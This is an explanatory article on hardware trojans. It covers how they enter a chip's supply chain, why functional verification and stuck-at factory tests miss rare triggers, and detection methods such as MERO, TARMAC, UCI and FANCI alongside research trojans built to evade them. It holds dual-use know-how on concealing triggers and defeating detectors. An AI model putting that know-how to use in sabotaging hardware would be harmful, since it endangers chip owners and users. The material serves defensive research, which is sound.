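# Hardware trojans that pass functional verification and post-fabrication testing

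## What is a hardware trojan, and where can one enter a chip?

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, concealed change to a chip's design or manufacture that adds, removes or weakens a function. The name comes from software, where a trojan horse is a malicious program disguised as a harmless one. A chip with a trojan typically passes its maker's tests and runs normally in its owner's product until a condition arises that the tests did not cover.

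Engineers usually divide a trojan into a trigger, which detects a particular condition, and a payload, which then does the harm. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's state cybersecurity agency, gives the example of a processor whose instruction decoder checks for a particular sequence of instructions. When the sequence appears, the processor stops executing instructions altogether.

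A digital chip is a network of logic gates, which compute simple functions of their inputs, and flip-flops, which each store one bit. A combinational trigger consists only of gates and responds to one combination of signal values at a single moment. A sequential trigger also has storage, often a counter, and responds to a series of events over many clock cycles. According to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), a trigger may also be always active, but most stealthy trojans stay dormant during normal validation and manufacturing test because their triggers require rare values or sequences. In the standard taxonomy, reproduced in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), the trigger and the payload can each be digital or analog. An analog trigger can respond to low supply voltage, transistor ageing or, as in the trojan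 A2, charge building up on a capacitor.

Payloads vary at least as much. Some leak secrets, for instance by sending a cryptographic key through small variations in power draw or radio signal strength. Others raise privileges, letting an ordinary program reach memory that the processor should reserve for the operating system. A payload can weaken cryptography by making a random-number generator less random, so that an attacker can guess the keys that depend on it. It can also act as a kill switch, disabling the chip on command. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which sorts trojans by their effects, also includes degraded performance.

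### Bugs, defects, counterfeits and backdoors

Intent separates a trojan from a design bug. Sisejkovic and colleagues include it in their definition because without intent the change is equivalent to a random fault. But a mistake that exposes protected memory can consist of exactly the same gates as a deliberate backdoor, so an inspector who finds them has to judge intent from other evidence, such as who wrote the code and whether an unusual condition in it has any innocent use.

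A manufacturing defect is an accidental physical flaw, such as a broken wire, at a random place on some chips in a batch. A counterfeit is a chip with a false identity, such as a recycled part sold as new. It may fail early, but it need not contain a hidden function.

Debug ports resemble trojans more closely because they offer a way into the chip. Designers add scan chains, which link flip-flops so that a tester can load and read their contents, and an interface, often the standard JTAG, for observing internal signals. The owner knows about a documented port and can lock or destroy it after testing. An undocumented port is harder to classify. In *Trojans in Early Design Steps*, Polian, Becker and Regazzoni do not count one alleged military-chip backdoor as an attack because it turned out to be an undocumented test feature.

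Authors also disagree on where "backdoor" ends and "trojan" begins. Polian and colleagues treat a backdoor, meaning access to confidential data, as one of the things a trojan can provide. Another usage reserves "backdoor" for something the original designer builds in and "trojan" for something an outsider inserts later. A malicious change by a rogue employee on the design team is therefore a trojan under the first usage and a backdoor under the second. The meaning of "trojan" has also widened. It first meant a change by an untrusted foundry, the factory that makes the chip, and some early papers called changes before manufacture "malicious insertions" or "rogue silicon". "Trojan" now covers both kinds of change.

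### From specification to finished chip

A chip design starts as a specification, then goes through a series of translations and passes between different parties along the way. Customers, engineers, domain experts and marketing staff negotiate the specification, and any of them could ask for something harmful that looks like a feature, such as an extra debug port or less frequent changes of a smart card's keys. Every later check relies on the specification being correct, so the main defence is for the whole team to read it carefully.

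Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's registers and the logic between them in a language such as Verilog. The design's owner holds this code, but parts of it may be third-party cores, which are ready-made blocks that other companies sell. An insider or a core vendor can insert a trojan at this stage. Simulation, code review and formal checks against the specification might find it.

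Next, a logic synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. The tool picks the gates from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gates and flip-flops suited to the foundry's process. Some owners run this step themselves, while others send their RTL to an external design house, which may then be the first outside party with full access to the design. Either the tool or its operator could add gates. The main check against this is an equivalence checker, a program that tries to prove that the netlist and the RTL compute the same functions.

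Placement and routing tools then give every cell a position and every connection a path. This produces the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, which goes to the foundry as a GDSII file. Whoever runs these tools could alter the layout, but the change would have to pass a layout-versus-schematic comparison, which checks the layout against the netlist. Polian and colleagues describe tools for this comparison as efficient, scalable and widely used.

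The foundry makes masks from the layout and chips from the masks. It has the complete geometry and can change it, or change the transistors themselves, without the change appearing in any design file. Polian and colleagues imagine a military system that shuts down when someone moves it from its permitted site. A foundry that worked out which block checks the GPS coordinates could disconnect that block's output with a minimal change. Only testing, measuring or imaging the finished chip can reveal such a change.

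Packaging and testing follow, at the foundry or at a contractor. A dishonest tester can pass bad chips, and a foundry that has the test patterns in advance can choose a trigger that none of them sets off. Some classifications list testing and assembly as stages where a trojan can enter. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, argue that a trojan circuit can get into the chip itself only before packaging. They still call testing a security-critical stage, because its failure would put unchecked chips on the market.

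Polian and colleagues observe that each step in producing a chip should output something equivalent to its input, or a more detailed version of it. A trojan breaks that agreement at the step where it enters, so a check can expose it only by comparing a version of the chip from before the insertion with one from after.

| Where the trojan enters | What remains clean | Comparison that could expose it |
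|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nothing | None; human review only |
| RTL, through a core or a tool that generates RTL | Specification | RTL against specification |
| Netlist, through a core or a synthesis tool | Specification, RTL | Netlist against RTL |
| Layout, through a core or a placement tool | Specification, RTL, netlist | Layout against netlist |
| Foundry | All design files | Finished chip against design |

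Within the design files, checking one stage against the previous one gets easier at later stages. Of trojans in the RTL, netlist and layout, Polian and colleagues rate those in the RTL as the hardest to detect and those in the layout as perhaps the least troubling. A successful equivalence check against the RTL would prove that a netlist contains no functional trojan, but the tools cannot handle circuits of arbitrary size. The check is also unavailable to the buyer of a core sold only as a netlist, because the vendor keeps the RTL. The buyer can only compare the netlist with its documentation.

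### Whom the defender still trusts

A threat model specifies which parties may be hostile and which are trusted. With a core vendor, a chip designer and a foundry, there are seven combinations in which at least one party is hostile. In the basic cases, only one is.

If a purchased core is malicious, the chip company still trusts its own engineers, its tools and the foundry. The core is a file, so the company can study it before paying for masks. But the vendor that wrote the core also wrote the documents that explain what it should do, so they may not be a reliable reference for checking it.

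If a designer is rogue or a design tool is corrupt, the defender can still rely on the specification, the foundry, and any design files made before that designer or tool was involved. Polian and colleagues think the large tool vendors are unlikely to cheat, because discovery would ruin them. They worry more about an intruder who breaks into a customer's network and swaps in an altered tool or changes the tool's settings. Such an intruder risks little and may never be identified. Because the checks are also software, a corrupt tool could skip a comparison or replace the simulation inputs with ones that never trigger the trojan, so the defender needs to ask which program produced a passing result.

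A defender worried about a malicious foundry trusts every design file, including the layout, and doubts only the silicon. This was the original worry, but Polian and colleagues are sceptical of it. Foundries are few and cannot quickly move their equipment, so a customer who discovered a manipulation could identify and sue the foundry. A foundry also gains little directly from sabotaging a customer's chip. This argument is strongest for a company that acts for profit, and weaker for a single bribed employee or a government willing to sacrifice a foundry's reputation for a military advantage.

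Rekhi and colleagues also rank the designer above the manufacturer as a threat, for technical reasons. On their scale from 0 to 10, a conspiracy of designer, integrator (who assembles the bought and in-house blocks) and manufacturer scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer 6. The designer knows the chip's internals and can pick a rarer trigger, while the manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to spot. The scores only rank the threats and are not based on measurements. Some trojans are also an exception to this reasoning, because the manufacturer can make them without extra hardware by changing the doping of existing transistors (the impurities that determine how they conduct).

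### Verification, testing and the missing reference

Functional verification checks before manufacture whether the design files behave as the specification says, while post-fabrication testing checks mainly whether each manufactured chip is a sound copy of the design. The expected results of a production test come from the design itself, so if the RTL already contains a trojan, a correctly made chip will contain it too and still pass. If the foundry adds the trojan, verification is already over, and production tests can miss it because engineers write them to find randomly placed defects rather than changes whose location an adversary has chosen.

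Both jobs would be easier with a golden reference, meaning a chip, layout or model that the defender trusts to be trojan-free and can compare with the suspect one. Often none exists. While a specification is being written, there is no earlier, correct one to compare it with. The buyer of a core would need a trojan-free version of the same core, and anyone who already had one would not need to buy from the vendor. The specification is a poor substitute because, as Polian and colleagues point out, it is often incomplete and omits details such as the exact behaviour in each clock cycle. Extra behaviour may therefore contradict nothing in it.

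An owner who suspects the foundry is better off, at least in principle, because the layout is a trustworthy reference. But checking a chip against the layout means seeing structures only nanometres across beneath layers of wiring. Comparing one chip's power draw or delays with another's is far less work, though it requires a chip known to be clean. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip made from them carries the same trojan, so the owner must either take sample chips apart to establish that they are clean or have a trusted factory make some.

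### The 2005 warning

The modern concern about hardware trojans dates to *High Performance Microchip Supply*, a February 2005 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. The task force began with economics. A leading-edge chip factory then cost close to three billion dollars, and more and more American companies were designing chips for foreign foundries to make. The task force expected 59 factories worldwide to be using 300-millimetre wafers, then the newest size, by the end of 2005. Sixteen would be in the United States, and at most three of those could make trusted chips for the military. The Pentagon had little leverage over this because it bought only 1 or 2 percent of the world's chips, down from 7 percent in the 1970s.

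The task force feared that "Trojan horses" might appear in unclassified circuits and let an adversary disrupt military systems at critical times. It wrote that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication" and that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably reveal a compromised part. The published support for this strong claim is thin. It consists of expert judgement, without experiments, on a slide from a briefing by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, a chip-industry research consortium. Goodall thought that testing a chip's signals thoroughly was "probably" as intractable as the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general solution, and that imaging would have to resolve individual devices through the package.

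The Pentagon had already begun paying for guaranteed access to a trusted foundry under a contract that could run for ten years. The Defense Science Board called this a good start on immediate needs but also asked for research, including a programme on designing chips whose trustworthiness could be evaluated later. The US defence research agency DARPA later funded several programmes on trustworthy chips, including TRUST, IRIS and SHIELD. Xiao, Forte and colleagues (2016) surveyed the lessons of the field's first decade in *Hardware Trojans*. By then, researchers had also assembled Trust-Hub, a public collection of trojan-infected designs for testing detectors. Germany's research ministry set up funding for trustworthy microelectronics for 2021 to 2024.

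Official thinking about trusted foundries also changed. A later Defense Science Board task force, on the cyber supply chain, concluded that the Pentagon could not afford to maintain its own foundry. It recommended a long-term strategy for using commercial foundries without relying exclusively on trust, according to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*.

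## Why do simulation and factory tests miss a rare trigger?

Engineers simulate a design before they pay for masks, and after manufacture a test machine applies patterns of ones and zeros to every chip. Both steps measure coverage, the percentage of items on a list that the tests have exercised. The list is based on the chip the engineers meant to build, so it includes a trojan's trigger only by accident, and a well-chosen trigger is too rare for the tests to set off by chance.

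### Coverage in simulation

A simulator is a program that calculates the value of every signal in a design in each clock cycle. Nobody can write enough tests by hand for a large chip, so engineers mostly use constrained-random verification, in which they write rules for valid inputs and a generator draws random inputs that obey them. *SoK* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up for one block of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The block decides whether a request may read, write or execute at a given memory address. For each run, the generator picks address ranges, permissions and a series of requests. A reference model works out the correct response to each request, and a "scoreboard" compares it with the block's response. Assertions, which are rules that the simulator checks throughout the run, catch errors such as a refused read that returns data anyway.

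Engineers measure coverage separately. Code coverage counts the parts of the RTL that the tests have exercised. *GoldenFuzz* (2025) lists lines, conditions, control-logic states and multiplexer switching as things to count, and *ReFuzz* (2025) adds branches and individual bits. Functional coverage counts situations that the engineers specified in advance, which for the OpenTitan block are the combinations of address range, permission and decision.

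Functional coverage can reach 100 percent on an infected design, because the people who listed the behaviours to test didn't know about the trigger. Code coverage is more likely to reveal a trojan in the RTL, since the trojan's own code counts towards the total, but the gap it leaves can be small. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) describes a trojan in which one line of code checks whether a received byte is a palindrome, and an extra term in an existing condition then blocks a reset. The simulator evaluates both lines whatever the data, so line coverage can be complete even if no palindrome is ever received. One random byte in 16 is a palindrome, so this trigger would not stay hidden for long. Condition coverage would show the gap, but among harmless ones that engineers document as unreachable. Some detection tools start from this kind of idle logic.

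### The stuck-at model

Factory tests are designed to detect accidental damage. Because a chip can be damaged in too many ways to list, test engineers use a simplified model, the stuck-at fault, in which a single line of the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the gates do. A circuit with a million lines has two million such faults. For each one, an automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) program searches for an input that would set the line to the opposite value and carry the difference to an output. To check whether the output of a two-input AND gate is stuck at 0, the tester sets both inputs to 1. A working gate then outputs 1, so a 0 indicates a fault. Scan chains make the search much easier by giving the tester direct access to the flip-flops.

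Fault coverage is the share of listed faults that the test patterns detect. If a foundry adds a gate to the chip, the gate's lines aren't on the list, so a fault coverage of 99 percent doesn't change. The lines that feed the extra gate still work, so they pass. Each of them probably takes both 0 and 1 during the test, but a trigger needs several of them to take particular values at the same time, and the ATPG program targets one line at a time.

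If the trojan was already in the RTL or netlist, the ATPG program's fault list includes the trojan's lines. To check that the trigger's output is not stuck at 0, the program has to find an input that fires the trigger. The resulting test may set off the trojan on every chip, but every chip will still pass because the expected responses come from the infected design.

### How long luck takes

Suppose a trigger fires when *n* input bits have one particular combination of values, and the inputs are uniformly random. The trigger has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of firing in each cycle, so the average wait is 2ⁿ cycles. For 24 bits, that is about 17 million cycles.

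| Trigger | Average wait in a simulator (1,000 cycles a second) | Average wait on a chip (a billion cycles a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 4.7 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| 32 bits | 50 days | 4 seconds |
| 48 bits | 8,900 years | 3.3 days |
| 64 bits | 585 million years | 585 years |

These times are averages. After 2ⁿ cycles the chance of having hit the trigger is 63 percent, and reaching 99 percent takes 4.6 times as long. Running a thousand simulators in parallel would cut the average wait to 17 seconds for the 24-bit trigger and 585,000 years for the 64-bit one. The right-hand column also understates the time for factory testing, since a tester that loads its patterns through scan chains needs many cycles for each try.

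Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Assurance*, examined AES-T1000, an encryption circuit from the Trust-Hub trojan collection that leaks its key after receiving one particular 128-bit plaintext. Part of the trigger logic, a table with only six inputs, did not change its output once in 20,000 random tests, presumably because the input values needed to change it were themselves rare.

An attacker can build a rare trigger from far fewer than 64 wires, because signals inside a circuit are far from equally likely to be 0 or 1, even when the inputs are random. If eight independent signals each had the required value half the time, all eight would have it together once in 256 cycles on average. But Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing*, calculated a chance of 2 in a million for an eight-signal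 trigger in a serial-port circuit, and 1 in a billion for a similar trigger in another benchmark.

Test inputs are not uniformly random either, which can help the defender or the attacker. In the OpenTitan example, the generator gives 98 percent of the weight to addresses in or near one selected range and 2 percent to the two ends of the address space. A trigger that needs an address near the range will fire much sooner than the table suggests, while one that needs an address between those regions will not fire at all. Rules that keep test inputs valid help the defender when the trigger is a well-formed series of requests, which uniformly random bits would hardly ever produce, but they help the attacker when the trigger breaks those rules. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work by Fern and others, who hid trojans in behaviour that the specification leaves undefined and triggered them with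 illegal inputs.

### Sequences and timers

A trigger that requires a sequence of values is much harder to set off by chance if an interrupted sequence has to start over. Suppose a trigger needs two particular 24-bit values. If they must arrive in consecutive cycles, the pair is as rare as a single 48-bit value, and a simulator would need thousands of years to hit it. If the trigger records that the first value has arrived and waits indefinitely for the second, the average wait is only twice that for a single 24-bit value, or 34 million cycles.

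Random testing cannot reach triggers that require long unbroken sequences. *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification* (Ganesan and Nuthakki, 2019) considers a trojan that activates after a processor has fetched one specific series of 256 instructions, then alters the instructions that follow. Even with only two choices at each step, there would be 2²⁵⁶ possible series. Tools that examine all possible inputs at once, cycle by cycle from a known starting state, also soon run out of time. The paper cites a study in which such a tool analyzed about 30 cycles of a large multicore chip's operation in 24 hours.

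A trigger can also count clock cycles regardless of the inputs, so no test pattern makes it run faster. A 56-bit counter takes about 2.3 years to finish on a chip running at 1 GHz, and would take 2.3 million years in the simulator running at 1,000 cycles per second. Unless the counter keeps its value without power, every restart resets it to zero, so this kind of trigger suits equipment that runs for years without a break. A tester with scan access could in principle load the counter with a value near its end, but only if its flip-flops are on the scan chain. Flip-flops added by a foundry would not be, and the analog trojan A2 counts without any flip-flops.

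### MERO and the hunt for rare signals

A tester can search for inputs that make rare events happen instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. The standard starting point is MERO ("multiple excitation of rare occurrence"), a method published by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues in 2009. It assumes that an attacker will build the trigger from signals that seldom take a certain value, since a trigger built from common values would go off in ordinary testing. There are too many possible trojans to list. A circuit with only 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals, and about 100 billion possible trojans if the place where the payload acts also varies. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore target the individual signals and rely on chance to produce the combinations.

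The program starts from a trusted netlist and simulates it with 100,000 random inputs, or vectors. A signal counts as rare if it takes one of its two values in at most 20 percent of the vectors. About a quarter of the signals in the benchmark circuits were rare. The program then sorts the vectors by how many rare signals each one sets to their rare values. It starts with the best vector, flips the input bits one at a time, and keeps each flip that raises this number. The improved vector joins the test set only if it brings at least one rare signal closer to a quota of *N* occurrences of its rare value. The search ends once every rare signal has met the quota. Most of the experiments used *N* = 1,000.

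Why should this fire a trigger that nobody has identified? Suppose the trigger consists of *q* independent signals, which take their rare values with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_q. A run of tests long enough to produce the rare value of signal 1 about *N* times will produce all *q* rare values together about

*N* × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*_q

times. With *N* = 1,000 and every probability at 0.1, a two-signal trigger should fire 100 times and a four-signal trigger once. For an eight-signal trigger the expected number is 0.0001. So a quota on single signals works well for small triggers and runs out quickly as they grow.

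Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on eight circuits from the ISCAS collections, small public benchmarks with up to 6,500 signals. They drew up to 100,000 random trojans per circuit and discarded those that no input could trigger. The table gives average percentages.

| Test set | Two-signal triggers fired | Two-signal trojans detected | Four-signal triggers fired | Four-signal trojans detected |
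|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at patterns | 74.6 | 58.1 | 19.7 | 13.4 |
| 100,000 random vectors | 98.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 72.3 |
| MERO | 99.4 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 82.8 |

The stuck-at patterns did badly, as expected, because they were designed for a different problem. MERO did only modestly better than random vectors, and on three of the eight circuits the random vectors detected slightly more trojans with four-signal triggers. But for two-signal triggers MERO needed only 14,534 vectors on average instead of 100,000, and shorter factory tests save money.

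The same experiments covered small counters, which activated the payload only after a two-signal condition had occurred a set number of times, up to 32. As the counters grew, average detection across three circuits fell from 94 to 88 percent for MERO and from 93 to 78 percent for random vectors. These counters never went backwards, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that the results may change for a trigger that can return to an earlier state. A 32-state counter is also far smaller than a 56-bit timer.

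### From single signals to combinations

*Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) repeated the comparison with eight-signal triggers and rarer signals. MERO fired 31 percent of triggers on average, and 0.2 percent on a MIPS processor. A million random vectors fired none on the processor. On one small circuit, half of the triggers did not fire even though MERO met its quota, with every rare signal occurring at least 1,000 times.

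The test-generation method TARMAC looks for combinations of rare signals directly. It treats the signals as points in a graph and joins two points if some input can give both signals their rare values at once. The signals in any trigger that can fire must form a clique, a group in which every point is joined to every other. TARMAC picks a rare signal at random and keeps adding others as long as a logic solver can find an input that gives the whole group its rare values, then uses that input as a test. Each test fires every trigger made from signals in its group, so an input that gives 200 signals their rare values at once fires some 55 trillion different eight-signal triggers.

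TARMAC activated 93 percent of the triggers on average with the same number of test vectors as MERO. On the MIPS processor, it activated 96 percent and finished in under six hours, compared with 76 hours for MERO. Lyu and Mishra assume that the tester can load every flip-flop through scan chains. *DETERRENT* (2022) adds that TARMAC's performance depends on which groups the random sampling picks.

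Jayasena and Mishra's *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events* uses ATPG, the software that generates factory tests, to handle larger designs. A test for "this line is stuck at 0" has to set the line to 1, so a commercial ATPG program can find an input that produces a rare 1 by generating a test for that fault. Combined with the search for cliques, this method detected every sampled trojan in seven ISCAS circuits, against 73 percent for TARMAC and 30 percent for MERO. On two complete RISC-V processor cores with about 350,000 and 500,000 signals, which TARMAC could not process, coverage was 59 and 55 percent. The larger core took more than six days, although the triggers came only from its 130 rarest signals. Industrial designs can have millions of nodes, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*.

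Reported detection rates vary considerably between research groups. For c2670, a benchmark circuit without flip-flops, Chakraborty and colleagues report that MERO detected 90 percent of trojans with four-signal triggers. Jayasena and Mishra, using the same quota and rarity threshold, report 28 percent for triggers of one to six signals. The ranking of the methods varies less than the percentages, though Mishra is an author of both papers that rank MERO last.

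All of these methods also assume that triggers consist of rare signals. Hu and colleagues point out that newer trojans often spread the trigger over several signals that each switch normally. Jayasena and Mishra discuss a trigger that combines bits from a shift register producing a pseudo-random sequence, where no single bit is rare. Their method can target such bits if an engineer already suspects them and adds them to the list by hand. If the inputs cannot control the register, the method does about as well as random testing.

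### Naming the target

A logic solver can quickly find inputs that produce a rare condition once that condition is specified. Saravanan and P D (2025), in *Logic Solver Guided Directed Fuzzing for Hardware Designs*, specified target values for groups of internal signals in 12 designs and used a solver to find inputs that would produce them. The solver succeeded every time, in under three seconds even for an encryption circuit with 159,000 gates. That study concerned ordinary bugs, but Jayasena and Mishra had a comparable result on trojans. In ten infected encryption circuits from Trust-Hub, including AES-T1000, their method reached every rarely used branch of the code, where the triggers were, within 11 seconds when scan chains were available. MERO reached none of the rare branches in eight of the ten circuits after 15 hours.

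So if the 128-bit trigger is in the engineer's netlist, a solver needs only seconds to find the input that activates it, even though random inputs would practically never hit it. If a foundry adds the trigger later, it isn't in that netlist for the solver to analyze, and the tester must again guess which signals it might use.

The buyer of a finished processor has no netlist. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried using a public design of the same kind instead. They ran benchmark programs on an open-source processor core, found events inside it that seldom happened, such as a misaligned memory access, and had a language model write short programs to cause them. When a program failed to compile or to cause its event, the model received the error and tried again. They then ran the programs on two other cores, which they treated as black boxes, and afterwards used those cores'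 code to count the events that had occurred. Of the rarest events (those with an activity measure of 5 percent or less), between 79 and 100 percent occurred in each part of one core, and 85 percent in the other.

These figures are not comparable with TARMAC's, because Hasan and colleagues count a combinational trigger as a single event, so one rare signal is enough, whereas Lyu and Mishra required eight at once. For sequences of events, coverage ranged from about 60 percent in the part of the core that fetches instructions to nearly 100 percent in the decoder and arithmetic unit. When Hasan and colleagues listed the events on the reference core, they also left out signals that never changed during the benchmark programs, and an attacker would find those signals especially attractive. The result is still useful to a buyer who would otherwise have only the manual.

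### When a trigger fires and nobody notices

To detect a trojan, a test must fire the trigger and carry the payload's effect to an output, and someone must compare that output with the right answer. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment on the c2670 circuit, 100,000 random vectors fired 93 percent of the four-signal triggers but exposed only 30 percent of the trojans. Where a trigger fired but the trojan was not exposed, later logic kept the payload's change from reaching an output, just as multiplying a sum by zero removes any error in it.

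Test engineers can improve detection by making more signals observable. When Chakraborty and colleagues also rewarded test vectors for doing this, detection on one small circuit rose by 6.5 percent, and adding five observation points to the same circuit raised it by about 4 percent. *Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware* describes a later method that selects vectors by whether they reveal an error at the places where a payload could act. But some payloads never produce a wrong logic value. For example, a trojan that leaks a key through the chip's power draw can be active throughout a test while every output bit is correct. In *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, Huang, Bhunia and Mishra therefore generate tests for use with physical measurements, which can detect a trojan that logic testing fails to activate fully or to observe.

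Testers may also lack correct outputs to compare against. A company that suspects its foundry can calculate them from its own design, but the buyer of a third-party core has no such reference. In simulation, the buyer can check only the properties that someone has written down. As Abarajithan and colleagues write, "Anything not checked remains invisible." Even if a random test activated the core's trigger, the simulator would record a pass if none of those properties covered the trojan's effect.

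## Can a tool find circuitry that ordinary use never exercises?

A trojan that passes functional verification has no visible effect during the tests, which can help reveal it, because a good test suite makes most of a design's logic do something. A tool could therefore give an engineer a list of the parts that did nothing. Since 2010, researchers have built several tools based on this idea, mostly for processors. Other researchers, and sometimes the same ones, have then built trojans that the tools miss. The tools analyze the RTL or the netlist, so they can help against a rogue designer or core vendor but not against a foundry.

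### A backdoor of about a thousand gates

*Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, by King, Tucek and colleagues (2008), gave defenders concrete examples of trojans to look for. Earlier trojans each performed one fixed task, such as leaking the key of one encryption circuit, but King and colleagues added small, general-purpose mechanisms to a processor and left the rest of the attack to software. They modified Leon3, an open-source processor with about 1.79 million logic gates in their set-up, and ran Linux on it on a reprogrammable chip.

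Their first version had 959 extra gates (0.05 percent more). After a particular series of bytes passed through it, the processor stopped checking whether a program had permission to use a given part of memory. An ordinary program could then change the operating system's records and give itself full administrator rights. The second version had 1,341 extra gates (0.08 percent) and could run a hidden program that other software could not see. An attacker could send this program in a network packet, which the operating system would inspect and discard, and then use a fixed password to log in to any account. In a simulator, another hidden program collected users' passwords and sent them out over the network.

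The two changes took 68 and 117 lines of code in a design of about 11,000 lines, and neither lowered the processor's clock speed. Benchmark programs ran 1.34 percent slower when an attacker logged in through the backdoor and stole a file, and 1.32 percent slower when the attacker did the same with the real password. The only obvious slowdown, 13 percent, came from a hidden program that stayed active the whole time.

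### Pairs of signals that always agree

An attacker can write malicious code in which every line runs during testing. For this reason, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, rejected the obvious way to look for unexercised circuitry, which is to check which lines of code the tests never run. Their example uses three selectors, each controlled by one of two bits, that pass on one of their two inputs. The first selector chooses between Good, the correct value, and Attack, the malicious value, to produce a signal X. The second does the same to produce Y, and the third outputs either X or Y. Attack reaches the output only when both control bits are 1. Tests of the other three settings run every line and produce the correct output each time.

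Hicks and colleagues' alternative, unused circuit identification (UCI), compares signals. It first lists every pair of signals in which data can flow from one to the other, directly or through other logic. The example has eight such pairs. UCI then runs the ordinary verification tests and deletes a pair from the list as soon as its two signals differ. (If there are flip-flops between them, it allows for the delay.) Suppose that Good and Attack have different values throughout:

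| Control bits | X | Y | Output | Pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Good | Good | Good | Attack and X; Attack and Y; Attack and output |
| Only the second is 1 | Good | Attack | Good | Good and Y; Y and output |
| Only the first is 1 | Attack | Good | Good | Good and X; X and output |

The only remaining pair is Good and the output. Replacing all the logic between those two signals with a plain wire would not have changed any test result, so UCI reports that logic as suspect.

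Hicks and colleagues tried UCI on the Leon3's instruction pipeline with three trojans similar to King's. For one that gave an ordinary program supervisor rights, the list began with 3,046 pairs. The tests supplied with the processor cut it to 103, the official certification tests for its instruction set to 87, and five additional tests to 39. One of those pairs belonged to the trojan, and the other 38 were false positives. UCI also found the other two trojans, with 38 false positives each.

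An engineer could review 38 pairs by hand, but Hicks and colleagues also automated the response. Their system, BlueChip, replaces each suspect piece of logic with a direct connection and adds a check that interrupts the processor whenever the removed logic would have produced a different value. Software then carries out the interrupted instruction in another way. A false positive therefore slows the processor somewhat but doesn't break it. BlueChip blocked all three attacks, although after one of them the processor kept interrupting itself and made no further progress. In normal use, programs ran about 1.7 percent slower on average.

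### Malicious logic that stays busy

Hicks and King also helped to defeat UCI a year later. UCI treats logic as suspect only if two connected signals agree in every test. Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) asked in *Defeating UCI* whether a circuit could make every connected pair disagree at least once in normal operation and still give the right output until its trigger fired.

They wrote a program to search for such circuits among combinations of common gates with one or two ordinary inputs and two trigger inputs. It aimed to cover circuits of up to three gates, with a ten-minute limit for each choice of gate types. The search found 2,317 circuits that could evade UCI, which computed 75 different functions in total. UCI would miss them even if the tests covered every possible input except those that fire the trigger.

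Sturton and colleagues' circuits evade UCI because the correct answer first appears at the output, so UCI has no earlier signal to match with it. In the selector example, Good is already correct when it enters the circuit, so UCI can match it with the output.

Sturton and colleagues built one of these circuits into the Leon3. It gave a program supervisor rights after a particular instruction had run twice in a row. The change added 19 lines of code and removed seven, and the processor still passed its certification tests. UCI flagged part of the trigger at first, because the instruction never occurred in the tests and the signals for detecting it stayed at 0. They then added a test that used the instruction once, and UCI no longer flagged the trigger. This broke their own rule that the attacker cannot change the tests, but they argue that an attacker who knew the tests could have picked an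 instruction that was already in them.

They also considered repairing UCI by having it break selectors down into simpler gates before its analysis, or look for logic that a single gate, rather than a wire, could replace. But the search had already found circuits that evade each repaired version.

A larger test suite does not help UCI either, because each new test can only remove pairs from the list. This reduces false positives, but it can also remove the pairs that point to a trojan. Each new test also gives the trigger another chance to fire and expose the trojan, but that chance is negligible for a long trigger, and Sturton and colleagues showed how to extend their circuits to triggers of any length.

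### Inputs that hardly matter

Two tools from 2013 identify idle circuitry by its inputs. FANCI, by Adam Waksman and colleagues, looks for inputs that rarely affect an output, while VeriTrust looks for inputs that never mattered during testing. *DeTrust*, by Zhang, Yuan and Xu, explains both with the same small circuit, whose output should be 1 only when two data inputs, *d*₁ and *d*₂, are both 1. A trojan adds two trigger inputs, *t*₁ and *t*₂. When both are 1, the output copies *d*₂ and ignores *d*₁.

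| *d*₁, *d*₂ | *t*₁, *t*₂ = 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FANCI gives each input a control value, which is the fraction of input combinations for which flipping that input changes the output. Flipping *t*₁ changes the output only when *d*₁ is 0 and both *d*₂ and *t*₂ are 1. This is true of two of the table's 16 combinations, one for each value of *t*₁, so the control value of *t*₁ is 2/16, or 0.125. By the same method, the control values of the other inputs are 0.125 for *t*₂, 0.375 for *d*₁ and 0.625 for *d*₂. FANCI then combines the four values, for instance by taking their mean, 0.3125, and flags the output if the result is below a chosen threshold.

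These scores would not stand out in a real design, but the trigger inputs' scores fall quickly as a trigger grows. If the circuit had 32 trigger inputs that all had to be 1, flipping any one of them would change the output in only about one combination in 8.6 billion. FANCI cannot check that many combinations, so it samples them, and Zhang and colleagues used a sample of 32,768.

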